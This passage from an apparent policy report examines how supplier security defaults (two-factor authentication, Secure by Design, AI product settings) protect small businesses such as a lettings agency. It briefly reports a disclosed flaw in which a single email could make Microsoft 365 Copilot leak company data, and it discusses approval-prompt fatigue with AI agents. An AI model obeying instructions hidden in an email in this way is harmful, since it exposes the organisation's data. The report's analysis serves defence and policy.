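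Google's result was more modest. Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported a 50% fall in compromised accounts among the more than 150 million people Google had automatically enrolled in two-step verification (2SV). Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* noted that Google did not disclose how many accounts that was. It is also unclear what Google compared. Kim describes a decrease among the enrolled users, while 9to5Google reported a comparison with people who weren't enrolled. If Google compared accounts before and after enrollment, the fall could reflect other changes at Google over the same months. A comparison with other users could reflect whom Google chose, since it started with people who had already set up backup contact details.

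Both companies sell the products they described, and neither published results by organisation size. The large number of customers who kept the setting is therefore better evidence for defaults than the 80% or 50% figures.

Microsoft has since made multifactor authentication mandatory for some users. *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication phase 2 starting in October 2025* describes a requirement that first covered the websites for managing Microsoft's cloud services, then other ways of managing them. Techzine reported that administrators of Microsoft 365 office software would be locked out without a second factor from February 2026. At the lettings agency, this would cover whoever manages the accounts, but the receptionist's mailbox might still depend on the default.

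Microsoft is moving customers from codes sent by text message to passkeys, which are logins that are stored on a device and that a fake website cannot capture. Forrester's *Microsoft Makes Passkeys Default* gives 1 September 2026 as the start date. Meyer and colleagues had found that text messages failed more often than an app (1.66% of attempts against about 1%). Microsoft prompts its customers to switch, while a firm following written guidance would have to notice such a finding and change its own settings.

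Supplier defaults and outsourcing don't help when the supplier doesn't offer the protection. A medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT that its new customer database did not support two-factor authentication. Its representative had raised the problem before the purchase, but the company bought the software anyway.

### Secure by design as a policy

In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from allied countries, including the UK, Germany and Australia, published joint "secure by design" principles that asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to sell products with the protective settings already on. CISA added a voluntary pledge in 2024.

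About 300 firms had signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge by April 2025, when the two officials leading the work, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned during wider staff cuts (Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025)). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve". A year later, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) described CISA as at its weakest after sweeping cuts to its staff and funding.

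CISA still promotes the idea. Its review of security flaws from 2024 and 2025 found that most break-ins came from opportunistic criminals scanning the internet for known weaknesses. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of flaws used by attackers belonged to types that have been among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Zorz concludes that too many software makers have moved too slowly. We can't tell from this figure whether the pledge worked, because the catalogue includes flaws older than the pledge and products from companies that never signed it.

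In November 2026 Lord and Zabierek started a nonprofit to continue the work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). They argue that the software industry rewards speed, so the burden of staying safe falls on those "least able to carry it" (Zabierek and Lord, 2026, *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*).

A voluntary pledge for suppliers has the same weakness as voluntary guidance for deployers, because careful suppliers are probably more likely to sign. The EU has instead made rules for suppliers mandatory through its Cyber Resilience Act. Makers of software and connected devices have had to report serious flaws since 11 September 2026, and from December 2027 they must also sell their products with secure default settings. Regulators would then supervise thousands of suppliers instead of millions of customers.

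### How much smaller firms already rely on suppliers

Many businesses already outsource security. DSIT found that 44% of micro businesses, 64% of small businesses, 70% of medium ones and 42% of large ones had an outside security provider. The share among micro businesses was up from 39% a year earlier. It is unusual for small businesses to lead large ones, but large firms probably need less outside help because they employ their own specialists.

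A provider can supply the expertise that the lettings agency lacks. The chief executive of one small business told DSIT that its IT provider "has the final say". Other businesses said their providers encouraged them to get Cyber Essentials, and a construction firm said its provider looked for weaknesses and fixed them. A change to one provider's standard set-up could therefore improve security at hundreds of firms that never read guidance.

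But those firms can rarely judge their provider. Only 12% of micro and 22% of small businesses had formally reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large ones. For 38% of all businesses, security was not a major concern when buying software because they bought from established companies. This is reasonable if those companies are careful about security, but it gives them little incentive to be careful.

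Indirect certification, where a firm points to a supplier's certificate, is another sign of this reliance. In the German study of company websites, most of the certified partners were cloud suppliers and data centres. Mirtsch and colleagues argue that these partners' certificates have a wider effect because each partner provides security to many customers. They consider this less likely with quality or environmental standards because companies can't outsource that work as easily.

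Far more firms must depend on a certified supplier than the roughly 800 that advertised one, since any firm that keeps its email with a large cloud company probably does. Small firms are therefore less exposed than their low certification rate suggests. Mirtsch and colleagues nevertheless ask whether it is enough for certificates to be concentrated among IT companies, and suspect a gap in manufacturing, where firms are connecting more of their machines.

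A supplier's certificate covers only the supplier's own work. A large IT company that houses customers' machines told DSIT, "What they run on it is nothing to do with us." If a twelve-person agency gives all its employees the same password, a former employee can still log in even if the data centre hosting its systems passes every audit.

### Dividing the work of AI safety

The developer of an AI model, or the software company that builds it into a product, can reduce some risks for every customer at once. Other risks depend on what the customer does with the product. For the lettings agency, the division looks roughly like this:

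| Risk | What suppliers can build in | What the agency still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks the assistant for help with fraud | Refusals and monitoring for misuse | Very little |
| Staff paste in tenants' bank details | Keeping business data out of training, short storage periods | Decide which tools staff may use, and for what |
| An AI agent sends emails or deletes files by mistake | Narrow access, approval before risky actions, a log | Choose which accounts to connect and who approves |
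| A letter gives the wrong notice period | Links to the official rules, a warning when unsure | Have somebody competent check it |
| The software scores applicants unfairly | Testing, published limits on use | Decide whether to use it at all, and who can stop it |

Suppliers do more for the agency in the upper rows. In the last two rows they can still help, but the outcome depends on the judgement and authority of people at the agency. Two-factor authentication is unusually easy to build in because the right setting is nearly the same for every customer, but an AI supplier doesn't know which of the agency's letters matter or who there would recognise a mistake in one.

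Some security problems in AI products work like the email example. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that could have let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a single email, even if nobody clicked on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This matters because many UK businesses have no policy of installing updates promptly.

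Defaults can also differ between two versions of the same product. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would train on conversations from personal accounts unless users opted out. The change did not apply to business accounts, so firms with business contracts were protected without doing anything. If a receptionist used a personal account at work, she would have had to find the setting herself, and her employer might not know that the account existed. The default widened the gap between firms that manage their AI tools and firms that don't.

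Approval prompts, where an AI agent asks before acting, are a weaker default than they look. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of such requests. Most requests may well have been harmless, but people who approve nearly everything are likely to miss a harmful one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

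An alternative is to restrict what the agent can reach. When Anthropic limited Claude Code to certain files and websites, approval requests fell by 84% in the company's internal use. Such limits should suit immature deployers better than approval requests do, because they work even if nobody reads the requests. But the figure is Anthropic's own and comes from programmers, who know more about software than most office staff. It can't show whether safer defaults help small deployers more than large ones.

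Even a supplier's careful limits can depend on file permissions that the customer set badly years ago. Microsoft 365 Copilot only uses files that the employee asking is allowed to open. If an agency once shared its payroll folder with everyone, a clerk who asks Copilot about salaries may now get an answer. Previously, she would have had to find the folder herself.

### The costs of relying on suppliers

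When many organisations use the same product, they share its failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines and hospitals with large IT departments. Akrites' open letter *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* warns that banks, telecoms companies and utilities run on the same free software components, and that AI can now find serious flaws in them within minutes. The technology companies and banks behind the letter plan to repair the components at their source, which would protect everyone who uses them.

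The same pattern applies to wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 lettings agencies each use a different assistant, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. About ten agencies would be affected every year. If they all used the same assistant, the average would be the same, but all 1,000 would be affected together about once a century and none in other years. For example, England's rules on ending tenancies changed in May 2026, and a shared assistant relying on older text could have given the same outdated answer to tenants all over the country. Its supplier could also correct the error everywhere within a day, if somebody noticed it.

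Dependence also gives power to the supplier, which can raise the price, withdraw a model or change a default to suit itself. A firm with no in-house expertise will find it hard to leave. The bank can negotiate its own terms and test a second supplier, while the agency accepts the standard contract.

Built-in safety may also make deployers less careful. Most large companies in the survey by Reuel and colleagues already considered the developers of AI models responsible for reducing the risks. AWS, Microsoft and Anthropic have obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covering AI services, so a deployer can now point to a certified partner for AI, as German firms do for information security. The agency could truthfully write on its website that its assistant comes from a certified supplier, and a tenant would have no way to know that nobody checks Friday's letters.

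A deployer may have to pay for a mistake even if its supplier did most of the work. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Whether a deployer can recover such a payment from its supplier depends on their contract, and standard software contracts usually cap what the supplier owes.

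The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets people claim directly against software makers for injury, damaged property or lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the extra month's rent a tenant pays after a letter gives the wrong notice period. The tenant would have to pursue the agency for that loss.
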